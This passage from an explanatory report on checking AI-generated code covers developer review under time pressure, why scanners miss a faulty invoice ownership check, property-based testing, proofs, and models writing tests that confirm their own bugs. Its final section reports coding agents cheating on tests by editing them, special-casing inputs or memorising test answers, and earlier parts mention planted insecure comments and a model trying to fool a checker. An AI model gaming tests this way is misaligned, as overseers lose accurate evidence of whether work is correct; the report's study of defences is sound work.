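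Developers who inspected diffs did approve several sensitive types of action less casually. They may be more careful people, but the format of the approval prompt could also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that prompts for file edits often include a preview of the change, while prompts for commands usually contain only the raw command. A preview would at least show the developer the faulty invoice comparison, which even a careful reading of an agent's request to run the tests would not reveal.

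### Time pressure and twice as many pull requests

Some of the developers who accepted insecure code blamed time pressure. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, one security specialist said he was too rushed to write secure code. Another tried to generate a random encryption key, ran into errors and, with time running out, used the tool's constant key. Practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues also said time pressure affects how closely they oversee an agent.

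These are people's own accounts. None of the studies in this section gave some developers less time than others and compared how much faulty AI-generated code they accepted. The evidence that time pressure leads developers to accept faulty code is therefore indirect, and the most detailed comes from a company where the amount of code grew much faster than the number of people checking it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. After adjusting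 for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues estimated that AI use multiplied pull requests by about 1.46.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer. If the percentages and the growth figure use comparable starting dates, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold.

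This pattern is consistent with people spreading a fixed amount of attention over more code. It does not prove that time pressure was the cause, because the company also chose to hand much of the reviewing to AI tools. People still scrutinized AI-written changes. After adjustment for author, month and size, these changes drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

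Data from other projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), pull requests from agents merged faster than those from people, but the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged from either. That study calculated a rate for each project first so that a few huge projects would not dominate the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, found that AI-assisted changes typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for much of it.

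### Why flat revert rates do not show equal security

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that merged drifted down only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, even fell a little. These numbers are good news about obvious breakage, but they reveal little about logic faults. A fault leads to a revert only if someone discovers it and decides to undo the change:

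revert rate from such faults = q × d × v

where q is the share of changes that contain the fault, d is the chance that someone discovers it during the study, and v is the chance that they undo the change instead of repairing it.

Suppose that teams revert 2% of changes, nearly always because something visibly broke. Suppose also that one change in 500 contains a fault like the one in the invoice function, and that someone discovers one in 20 of these faults during the study, after which the team always reverts the change. Such faults then account for 0.01 percentage points of the revert rate. If they became twice as common, the rate would rise from 2.00% to 2.01%, and nobody would notice. These figures are invented, but d is likely to be small for any fault that ordinary users never run into.

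A team may also fix the faulty line and leave the rest of the change in place. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times at the company, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within one or two weeks of merging an AI-written change. That check would miss faults that stayed hidden for longer, and it was rough because the data did not show which files each change touched. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and note that their measures miss defects and incidents.

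### Making acceptance more careful

Making smaller changes, requiring an explanation of each security decision, and setting aside time for reading are reasonable responses to these findings. None of the studies in this section tested these measures, so a team should treat them as sensible experiments.

Smaller changes should help because developers report trouble with large ones, and AI-written changes tend to be larger. At the company with the doubling target, the median was 66 changed lines for AI-written pull requests and 41 for others. But splitting work means more approvals, and a split by line count could separate an access check from the code that supplies its values. Giving each security decision its own change would be better. For the invoice page, the developer could first accept the function that loads the invoice and checks its owner, and then accept the layout.

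The required explanation can be very short. Wherever the code decides who may do something, the developer writes down which values it compares, where each one comes from and who can change it. For the faulty invoice function, the developer would write that the account number comes from the request and that the customer can change it, which exposes the fault. The developer should write this without the model's help, because a model that misunderstood the rule may explain its mistake convincingly, which could make the developer more confident in bad code.

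A little indirect evidence supports making people think before they accept output. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 87% of the secure answers in the assistant group differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. One developer in the poisoned-assistant experiment decided to work out her own solution before consulting the tool, and wrote safe code for the command task. But she still used a constant key in the encryption task, so thinking first did not make up for a gap in her knowledge.

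Reading time has to grow with output. If a developer spends 15 minutes reading each change, reading 21.2 changes a month takes 5.3 hours and reading 44.3 takes about 11. The median change at the company also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so if reading time rises in proportion to length, the monthly total is about 19 hours. A manager who sets a target for merged changes without scheduling those hours is in effect asking developers to read less. He et al. recommend planning review capacity alongside output and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, but they did not test this advice.

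A team can also reduce the number of approval prompts an agent shows. In a correctly isolated environment, without passwords or access to live systems, the agent can run routine commands without asking. The remaining prompts should cover actions with serious consequences and describe their effects. Reviewers then have more attention for the edits themselves, where a logic fault would be.

A team that wants to know whether a measure works can test it on a copy of its codebase. It could tell developers that some changes in the trial will contain planted faults, give half the developers the new procedure, and count how many faults each group accepts. The team would need nearly 60 independent decisions under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 50% to 25%.

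## Scanning the code with static analysis

A rushed developer may skim the invoice function, but a scanner applies the same rules to every line each time it runs. Teams usually run scanners automatically on each change, so they take little of anyone's time until they raise an alarm. Scanners are good at finding faults that look the same in every program, such as SQL injection. The faulty account comparison breaks only the shop's own rules, which a standard scanner doesn't have.

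### From source code to an alarm

Suppose that the shop's assistant has also written a product search:

```python
def search_products(request):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return render(db.execute(query))
```

The function pastes the customer's text into a database command. A quotation mark in that text can end the product name early, and the database then treats the rest as part of the command. Scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL can find this fault in three steps:

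1. Parsing. The scanner turns the file into a syntax tree, which records the structure of the code. In the tree, the function's first line is an assignment with the variable `name` on the left and a lookup in `request.args` on the right.
2. Pattern rules. The scanner compares the tree with a list of suspicious shapes. A simple rule might look for strings joined together inside a call to `db.execute`. That rule misses this function, because the joining happens one line earlier.
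3. Taint analysis. The rules name sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where it can do harm. They also name sanitizers, which make data safe. The scanner marks `request.args["name"]` as untrusted and carries the mark to `name`, then to `query`, then into `db.execute`. It finds no sanitizer on the way and raises an alarm.

The usual fix is `db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?", [name])`, which sends the name separately from the command. A well-written rule treats only the command text as a sink, so it no longer flags the call.

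The same rule works for every program that uses this database library, because no developer wants customers to rewrite database commands. Following data this way is the most common technique among the 246 security analyzers surveyed in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026).

### The invoice function in the same scanner

With the faulty comparison in place, the invoice function reads:

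```python
def get_invoice(request, user):
    invoice = load_invoice(int(request.args["invoice_id"]))
    if user.account_id != int(request.args["account_id"]):
        raise Forbidden()
    return render(invoice)
```

The code parses without errors. Pattern rules find no weak encryption and no commands built from strings. Some rule sets also flag pages that lack an access check, but this page has one.

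Taint analysis starts from two sources, the invoice number and the account number. The invoice number passes through `int` into `load_invoice`. A whole number cannot carry a database command, so the scanner has no reason to report an injection. The account number ends up in a comparison, which is not a dangerous operation. The scanner therefore reports nothing, just as it would for the correct version.

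No general rule can separate the two versions, because the difference depends on who is allowed to read an invoice. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) discusses an invoice page with no ownership check and points out that the same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. A rule could flag every page that loads a record by a number from the request, but it would also flag the correct invoice function and much of the rest of the shop's code.

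Semgrep, which makes the scanner of the same name, acknowledges that traditional tools miss insecure direct object references and broken authorization, although it says so while promoting an AI product meant to find them. CodeQL has a query for insecure direct object references in C#, but Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found no equivalent among its access-control queries for Python, Java and JavaScript.

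### Writing a rule for the shop

A team can supply the missing knowledge in a custom rule. For the faulty comparison, the rule could treat the request as a source and any value compared with `user.account_id` as a sink. It would flag the faulty line, but it might also flag the correct one, because some tools assume that a function called with untrusted input returns untrusted output, and `load_invoice` receives the invoice number from the request. To prevent this, the rule's author would have to declare that tracking stops at `load_invoice`.

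Even then, the rule would raise false alarms. A page that lists all an account's invoices may take the account number from the request, check that it matches the customer's own, and load only that account's invoices. This is safe, but the rule would flag it. The rule would also miss a page with no check at all.

A stricter rule could require the code to compare `invoice.account_id` with `user.account_id` on every path between loading an invoice and showing it. That covers both the wrong check and the missing one. But support staff may need to see other people's invoices, so the rule needs exceptions, and addresses and refunds need separate rules. Applications also enforce ownership in several ways, such as a database query limited to the customer's own rows or a permission function in another file, and a rule written for one of these won't match the others.

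Most of the effort probably goes into finding out what the policy is. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that teams rarely document it and that the source code is often its only real specification. Someone has to agree on the policy with the people who run the product, write the rule, test it on correct and faulty examples, and update it when the code changes.

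Reorganizing the code can make the rule much simpler. The shop could create one function, `load_own_invoice(user, invoice_id)`, whose database query requires both the invoice number and the customer's account to match. A pattern rule could then forbid `load_invoice` everywhere else, apart from a short list of staff pages. The scanner would again be looking for a forbidden call, which it does well. The scan would not show that `load_own_invoice` is correct, but reviewers would have one function to examine instead of dozens.

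### Rice's theorem and ordinary engineering limits

People sometimes explain scanners' failures with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever shows a stranger an invoice. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, imagine a program that runs a long calculation and shows a stranger an invoice only if the calculation finishes. A perfect scanner would have to work out whether the calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A scanner that always gives an answer must therefore miss some faults or raise some false alarms, but the theorem doesn't determine how many.

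The faulty invoice function passes because the scanner doesn't have the ownership rule, not because of Rice's theorem. The function has five lines and no loops, so a tool that had the rule could check it easily. Without the rule, even a hypothetical scanner not limited by Rice's theorem would have no property to check.

Other misses come from practical limits that better tools could reduce:

- Calls across files. An access check may sit several files away from the page it protects. Following every call takes time, so tools stop at some depth or after some number of steps.
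- Unknown frameworks. If the rules do not list a framework's request object as a source, the scanner may miss even a plain SQL injection.
- Incomplete code. According to *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026), which deals with C and C++, CodeQL needs a codebase that compiles, while Semgrep can also match patterns in fragments.

### Screening code that followed a planted comment

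Munir and colleagues had ten models complete programs containing insecure instructions and measured how many of the vulnerable completions a scan would stop. They tried the free Python scanner Bandit, a taint analyzer, and the small language model Phi-3, which judged the code.

| Screen | Share caught, full reference | Share caught, leave-one-out reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
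| Taint analysis | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Phi-3 as judge | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

The full reference is partly circular, because the three screens are among the five detectors whose alarms define a vulnerable completion. If only Bandit raises an alarm, the completion is labeled vulnerable and Bandit is credited with a correct detection, even if the code is harmless. The leave-one-out reference excludes the screen being tested from the detectors that supply the label. With this reference, the figures fall by only 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, so the circularity did not inflate them much.

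Two problems remain even when one detector is left out. A fault that all five missed is absent from both references, which makes every screen look better than it is. The judge also contributed to a large share of the labels, and no person checked them. If Phi-3 often flagged safe code, Bandit and the taint analyzer look worse than they are, because they were marked down for correctly not flagging it. The 21.6% that got past all three screens are also uncertain, because only the other two detectors can have flagged them. One looks for leaked passwords and keys, and the other is the pattern detector that may fit the requested weaknesses too closely.

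Munir and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for each detector. A detector that flagged everything would score 100% in this table, so Phi-3's 71.0% alone does not show that it is the best. The five detectors together flagged few answers to the ordinary, low-risk tasks, so Phi-3 was not flagging everything, but its false-alarm rate could be much higher on real web code.

### Recall on known faults

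Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real system, so researchers measure recall on faults they already know about. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), human reviewers labeled 1,080 Python samples, which avoided testing analyzers against labels that analyzers had produced. GPT-4o had written the samples for 108 tasks, each aimed at one type of weakness, and the reviewers found that weakness in 39% of the samples. CodeQL caught 34% of the faulty samples and Semgrep caught 54%.

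These misses would not have shown up in the overall totals. Semgrep passed 60% of the samples and the reviewers passed 61%, but their verdicts differed on roughly a third of them. A team that only compares the number of alarms with an expected fault rate could easily conclude that its scanner works.

Scanners can do far worse on faults that their rules do not cover. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a solver that searches for input values satisfying given conditions, to prove 90 faults in AI-generated C and Python code. CodeQL found none of them. The other tools together caught two, and only because the same code also contained a function that a Semgrep rule forbids. According to the paper, CodeQL needs a traceable flow or a known unsafe pattern to detect integer overflow, in which a result is too large for its variable, while Z3 analyzes the arithmetic itself. Detecting this kind of overflow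 does not require knowing the product's policy, so better rules could help.

Static analysis tools detect almost no access-control flaws. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications, half of which were the same type as the invoice fault. CodeQL and Semgrep detected none of them. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings in these applications, of which 66 were in the right file or on the right page, but none described the flaw.

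Khan's thesis shows how a long list of alarms can mislead. After he removed false alarms, which were 34% of the total, 107 scanner findings remained across 75 generated web backends. Nearly half came from the task about role-based access, but over three quarters of those were passwords and keys written into the code, not access-control faults. The scanners did not flag registration pages that let new users make themselves administrators, a fault Khan found by hand.

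A recall figure also means little without the alarm rate on sound code. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran Semgrep on nearly 20,000 cases from a decade of C and C++ development. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the repaired ones, so an alarm gave almost no information about whether the fault was present. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in 69 access-control flaws and their repairs. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its alarms are better read as chance hits than as detections.

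### Nine true alarms and 48 false ones

As with the detectors for malicious rule files, most alarms will be false if few completions are faulty. Suppose a team scans 1,000 completions, of which 40 are faulty. The scanner has Bandit's recall of 21.4% and flags an assumed 5% of the sound completions.

true alarms = 40 × 0.214 ≈ 9

false alarms = 960 × 0.05 = 48

Only 15% of the scanner's alarms are correct, and it misses 31 faulty completions. A clean scan is also weak evidence that a completion is free of faults, since it lowers the chance of a fault only from 4.0% to 3.3%.

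The assumed 5% may be too generous for code that handles user input. The results of Firouzi and Ghafari imply false-alarm rates of about 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep, on tasks designed to be risky. With the same 1,000 completions, the three cases would compare as follows:

| Case | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Faulty completions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
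| Bandit's recall, assumed false-alarm rate | 21.4% | 5% | 9 | 48 | 31 |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o samples | 34% | 10.7% | 14 | 103 | 26 |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o samples | 54% | 31.9% | 22 | 306 | 18 |

A test with newer models also produced mostly false alarms. In *AI-Generated Code Security Study 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran five free scanners with their default rules on 534 samples from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. He judged 175 of the 1,173 findings (15%) to be real. The match with the illustration is a coincidence. Cankurt published the study on his own site without peer review, and he counted borderline cases as false. He also looked only at code that a scanner had flagged, so his study does not measure recall.

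Frequent false alarms may also make developers less attentive, as frequent approval prompts seem to do. A team can switch off rules that have never found anything in its codebase, but it should first test each one on code known to contain the fault it targets, since a rule may have found nothing only because the fault has not come up yet.

### Combining scanners with language models

A language model can filter out false alarms after the scan. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that combining static analysis with a language model has removed most false alarms in industry while keeping recall high. It also reports that coding agents used as filters may suppress real vulnerabilities. In the illustration, a filter that removed nine tenths of the false alarms would leave about five, along with at most nine true ones. The 31 faulty completions that raised no alarm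 would still pass, because the filter only checks alarms.

A language model can also help before the scan. In a method called IRIS, the model identifies the functions in a codebase that are sources and sinks, and CodeQL then follows the data between them. This helps with unfamiliar frameworks but not with the invoice function, because IRIS has no query for authorization.

To find authorization faults, a tool has to infer the policy from the code. ABSENTIA, a tool by Duarte and colleagues, first maps an application's routes (the addresses it answers and the code that handles each one). For every route, a model generates a description of what the code should guarantee, such as that only the owning account receives an invoice. The model then looks for the code that enforces this guarantee and tries to describe a request that would bypass that code.

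ABSENTIA detected 19 of the 30 published flaws, and it stopped reporting 17 of those once the developers had repaired them. The same model, working as an ordinary agent without the map, found three. That agent could take 200 steps but used 59 on average, usually because it declared itself finished. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making the model examine every route. Another model could confirm only 51% of ABSENTIA's findings, so a team would still have to read many doubtful reports.

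Yang and colleagues divide the work differently in their tool, FLINT. A language model lists the places where a page uses stored data and the checks that supposedly protect them. A separate program without a language model then traces whether each compared value comes from the logged-in user, the request or the stored record. A check counts only if it ties the user to the record. The check in the faulty invoice function fails because it compares a value from the user with one from the request instead of one from the invoice, and FLINT can determine this without a rule written for invoices.

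The researchers' main example is a real fault of this kind. A business-analytics product called a permission function to check whether the user could delete an access token, but the call described the token using the user's own identity. The check always passed, so anyone who learned another user's token identifier could delete that token. When the researchers showed the code to the language model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working exploit. In the largest group, 41 vulnerabilities, the code checked the wrong object.

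On the 69 known flaws and their repairs, Yang and colleagues compared FLINT with the same language model used in other ways:

| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, shown the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code with the same model | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex with the same model | 97.1% | 22.9% |

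The two coding agents did better than FLINT on both measures, even though Yang and colleagues had developed FLINT while running it on these cases. An ordinary agent did much worse in Duarte and colleagues' test, where it found three of 30 flaws. That agent used a different model and had to search whole applications with a median of 220 routes, while Yang and colleagues told their agents which page to examine. An agent that is good at judging a given page may still miss a flaw because it never opens the page containing it.

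Someone who tampers with code can mislead a language model with a comment or a convincing check, but FLINT does not clear a page based on the model's judgment alone. The researchers had a model try to get unprotected pages accepted by pointing to real but irrelevant code. It succeeded with three of 34 known vulnerabilities at first and with none after they tightened the rules, though later attempts found a few more holes, which they then closed. FLINT can also miss a vulnerability if the model leaves a use of stored data off its list, because FLINT checks only the uses on that list.

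Products that combine a scanner with a language model are already on sale, and Semgrep says its product can identify insecure object references and broken authorization. A team considering one should ask how much it flags across a whole application. On five complete applications, FLINT flagged 49% of the 786 request-handling functions as definite findings of some grade. Its highest grade covered only 5.3% of the functions, few enough for a team to read by hand. But on the known flaws, that grade alone caught 47.9% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 85.2% for all grades together.

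## Testing the code against what it must do

A test can distinguish the faulty invoice function from the correct one even when a scanner that lacks the ownership rule cannot. Whoever writes the test decides beforehand what the right answer is for a chosen request. The test then runs the function on that request and compares the result with that answer, so how convincing the code looks doesn't affect the outcome.

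Someone therefore has to write the rule down first. "Customers can view their invoices" is too vague, because both versions of the function satisfy it. A usable rule specifies the outcome and the facts that decide it. For example, the function serves an invoice if the database lists the logged-in account as its owner, and otherwise refuses, whatever account number the request contains. The rule must also include any exceptions, such as the one for support staff, or the tests will fail on correct code.

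### Three tests for one function

With the rule in hand, a tester could write these three tests in Python:

```python
def test_owner():
    assert served(user=5, owner=5, requested=5)

def test_stranger_naming_the_owner():
    assert not served(user=7, owner=5, requested=5)

def test_stranger_naming_himself():
    assert not served(user=7, owner=5, requested=7)
```

The helper `served` stores an invoice for `owner`, calls the invoice function as `user` with `requested` as the account number in the request, and reports whether the invoice came back.

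The first is a functional test, which checks that the intended use works. The other two are security tests, which check that a forbidden use fails. Only the third test exposes the fault. The faulty function passes the first two, although it refuses the stranger in the second for the wrong reason.

Many testers would stop after the second test, which amounts to opening a copied link. A tester has to notice that the customer controls the account number in order to think of the third. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not reveal the missing test, because the first two already run every line of the function and take both branches of its `if`.

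### Random requests and a property

The rule can also take the form of a property, a statement that must hold for every input:

the function serves the invoice ⇔ the user's account = the invoice's account

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". In property-based testing, software generates many inputs and checks the property on each one, so nobody has to think of the third case in advance. A minimal version draws three account numbers at random:

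```python
for _ in range(16):
    user, owner, requested = (randint(1, 10) for _ in range(3))
    assert served(user, owner, requested) == (user == owner)
```

The correct and faulty versions disagree when exactly one of `owner` and `requested` equals `user`. With ten accounts, the probability of that is

2 × (1/10) × (9/10) = 0.18

The chance that 16 tests all miss the fault is 0.82¹⁶, or about 4%, so the tests have about a 96% chance of finding it. In half of the disagreements, the faulty version refuses a rightful owner who names another account. If the team checked only that strangers never get in, it would need 34 tests for the same 96% chance.

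This fault shows only when two account numbers match, which almost never happens when they are drawn at random from a realistic range. With a million accounts, the two versions disagree in about two of every million tests, so the team would need about 1.5 million tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A pool of just two accounts works much better because it has only eight possible combinations. The team can run them all, and the versions disagree on four.

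The main work in writing a property is coding a second way to work out the right answer. For invoices this is a single comparison, but for a complicated refund it could take almost as much code as the function itself. In that case, the team can test a weaker property, such as that a refund never exceeds the payment. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had a model write property-based and example-based tests for 16 programming problems whose standard solutions had failed stricter tests. They recommend using both kinds.

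### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs, and many fuzzers favor inputs that reach code not yet executed. Most fuzzers look for crashes. The faulty invoice function never crashes, so a fuzzer would find the fault only if the team added the ownership property as a check.

Property-based tests and tools that search for crashes can find different faults. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent wrote property-based tests for ten programs, including compilers and databases, taking most of the properties from the documentation. The tests found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed, and most of the reported bugs were wrong results. On the compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. The study is good evidence about generated tests, but because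 the programs were established software such as PostgreSQL, it is only indirect evidence about generated code.

The study also found that some properties are hard to check because the relevant behavior does not appear in the program's output. A web shop might correctly refuse to show an invoice but still copy its contents into a log that others can read. A test that checks only the web page would pass.

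Fuzzing takes computing time, and someone has to write a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the code. *SAFuzz* (2026) describes a system for generated code in which a language model writes the harness. The system then predicts how risky each piece of code is, skips code it rates as safe and spends more time on the rest. That is sensible for finding crashes, but the system might well rate the faulty invoice function as safe and skip it.

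### Comparing independent implementations

When the right answer is hard to calculate, a team can have several models write the same function and look for inputs on which the versions disagree. Each disagreement means that at least one version is wrong or the requirement is unclear. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) note in *DIFUZZI* that comparing programs on generated inputs often takes a lot of manual work, because someone has to build an input generator that suits the programs. Their tool has a language model write the generator.

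Agreement between separately written versions proves much less, because they tend to share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification. They replaced the programmers with coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. They kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests and ran them on a million more inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many versions computed the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this mistake appeared across languages and vendors.

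Voting among the versions still helped. A single version averaged 387 failures per million inputs, while a majority vote of three averaged 131. But one version accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five versions raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. Versions from different models shared fewer failures than versions from the same model, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. Shared failures were more common on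 edge cases, which suggests that voting will be less effective against logic faults.

Generating five versions of the invoice function takes little effort, but someone has to settle every disagreement between them. If ownership is missing from the request, all five may contain the same faulty comparison and agree despite the error.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every possible input, including those no test would try. The team writes the property in a precise logical language, and a program called a verifier checks whether the code satisfies it. For the faulty invoice function, no valid proof exists because the third test is a counterexample.

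Language models have become fairly good at writing code together with such proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), they had to write code that a verifier accepted as meeting a formal specification. Counting a problem as solved if any tested model succeeded, they solved 82.2% of the problems in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (which checks Rust code) and 26.8% in Lean. The best single model on Verus, GPT-5, solved 30.9%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the gap between languages to automation, since Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean relies on explicit proof steps. On a different task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models probably do better.

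A proof takes a lot of work for a web shop. The benchmark supplied a formal specification of each task, but the shop would have to write its own, describe its database and web framework to the verifier, and rewrite the Python function in a language the verifier understands. This could be worthwhile for one small function that decides who owns what, but hardly for a whole shop.

The proof is also useful only if the property is right. If someone writes that the user's account must equal the account in the request, the verifier will certify the faulty function as correct.

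### When one model writes both code and tests

The same thing can happen to ordinary tests if the model that wrote the code also writes them. A model that reads the faulty invoice function may infer that the account number in the request is supposed to decide access. It could then write a test that expects account 7 to receive account 5's invoice when account 7 gives its own number in the request. This test covers the case that should reveal the fault, but it passes because the expected result is wrong.

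In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had each model write tests in two ways. When the model continued the conversation that contained its faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it started a new conversation with only the task description, they detected 25%. Line coverage did not reveal this difference, because it was above 95% in nearly every case.

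When the model saw both the description and the code, its tests detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests did not remove the effect either. Even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions without the code were better than tests written from the full description with the code.

The weak point of generated tests seems to be their expected answers. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault, which means running an input on which the code gives a wrong result, and detecting it, which also requires the test to expect the right result. They collected 6,066 faults in generated code and sampled sets of generated tests that reached high coverage. The tests triggered roughly a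 third of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%. They had discarded the easy faults, more than half of the original collection, so these results apply only to the harder ones. Having a model rewrite the expected answers from the task description raised detection by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

Mutation testing did no better than coverage in this experiment. It makes small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail, so it measures how well the tests detect changes from the code's current behavior. If that behavior is wrong, a high score can be harmful, because thorough tests of the faulty invoice function would fail as soon as someone fixed it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise found that coverage can stop being a useful guide to bug detection when a model writes the tests from buggy code.

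The same problem occurs in real software. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. One method, meant to compare two pieces of text, wrongly returned false when Java stored them as different types, and a model wrote a test that expected this wrong answer. The models wrote more tests that confirmed the bug, and fewer that exposed it, when given the buggy methods than when given the repaired ones. To counter this, the researchers had a model describe what each method was meant to do, then write tests from that description. This exposed more bugs, but only when they removed the code from the prompt completely.

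People do not necessarily write better tests than models. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model with relevant project context caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison may be unfair to people, because a project's own tests have often already missed the bugs that reach a released program. Still, it suggests that a model can write useful tests when it has good information about the intended behavior.

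A team should therefore write the requirement before the code exists and generate tests from it in a new session without access to the code. This keeps faulty code from influencing the tests, but the model may still misread the requirement the same way twice. Even the fresh sessions missed three quarters of the faults. For the few rules on who may see or change something, a person who knows the product should write the expected answers. The invoice function requires eight yes-or-no answers.

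### Agents that fit the code to the tests

Even good tests can fail to catch bad code if the agent can change them or tailor its code to them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering tests so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a test might pass only if the code reports that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the task and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

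GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real software projects with one altered test value, but only 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, while others added a special case to the code for the tested input. The special case creates a new logic fault because the function then gives a wrong answer for that input.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, found cheating rates on impossible puzzles of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna problems with a faulty test, and 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents were told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported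 the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's successful cheat.

Both experiments used tests that no honest solution could pass, so the rates do not show how often agents cheat on ordinary work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tests that an honest solution could pass. Agents built 30 systems, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They passed nearly all the visible tests, which checked individual features, but often failed hidden tests that combined those features. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The paper calls this gap reward hacking, although some of it may be honest failure to make the parts work together. In one clear case of reward hacking, an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized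 test inputs.

These studies point to some inexpensive precautions:

- Make the test files read-only for the agent. This stops it from editing them but does not prevent special cases in the code.
- Keep some tests hidden. In *ImpossibleBench* hiding all the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, so a team could show them some tests and hold back the rest.
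- Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicts the requirement. On one set of puzzles, wording of this kind cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. In the larger projects, a formal option to hand the task to a person cut it from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- Avoid telling the agent that passing the tests is all that counts.

### Logic that waits for a rare input

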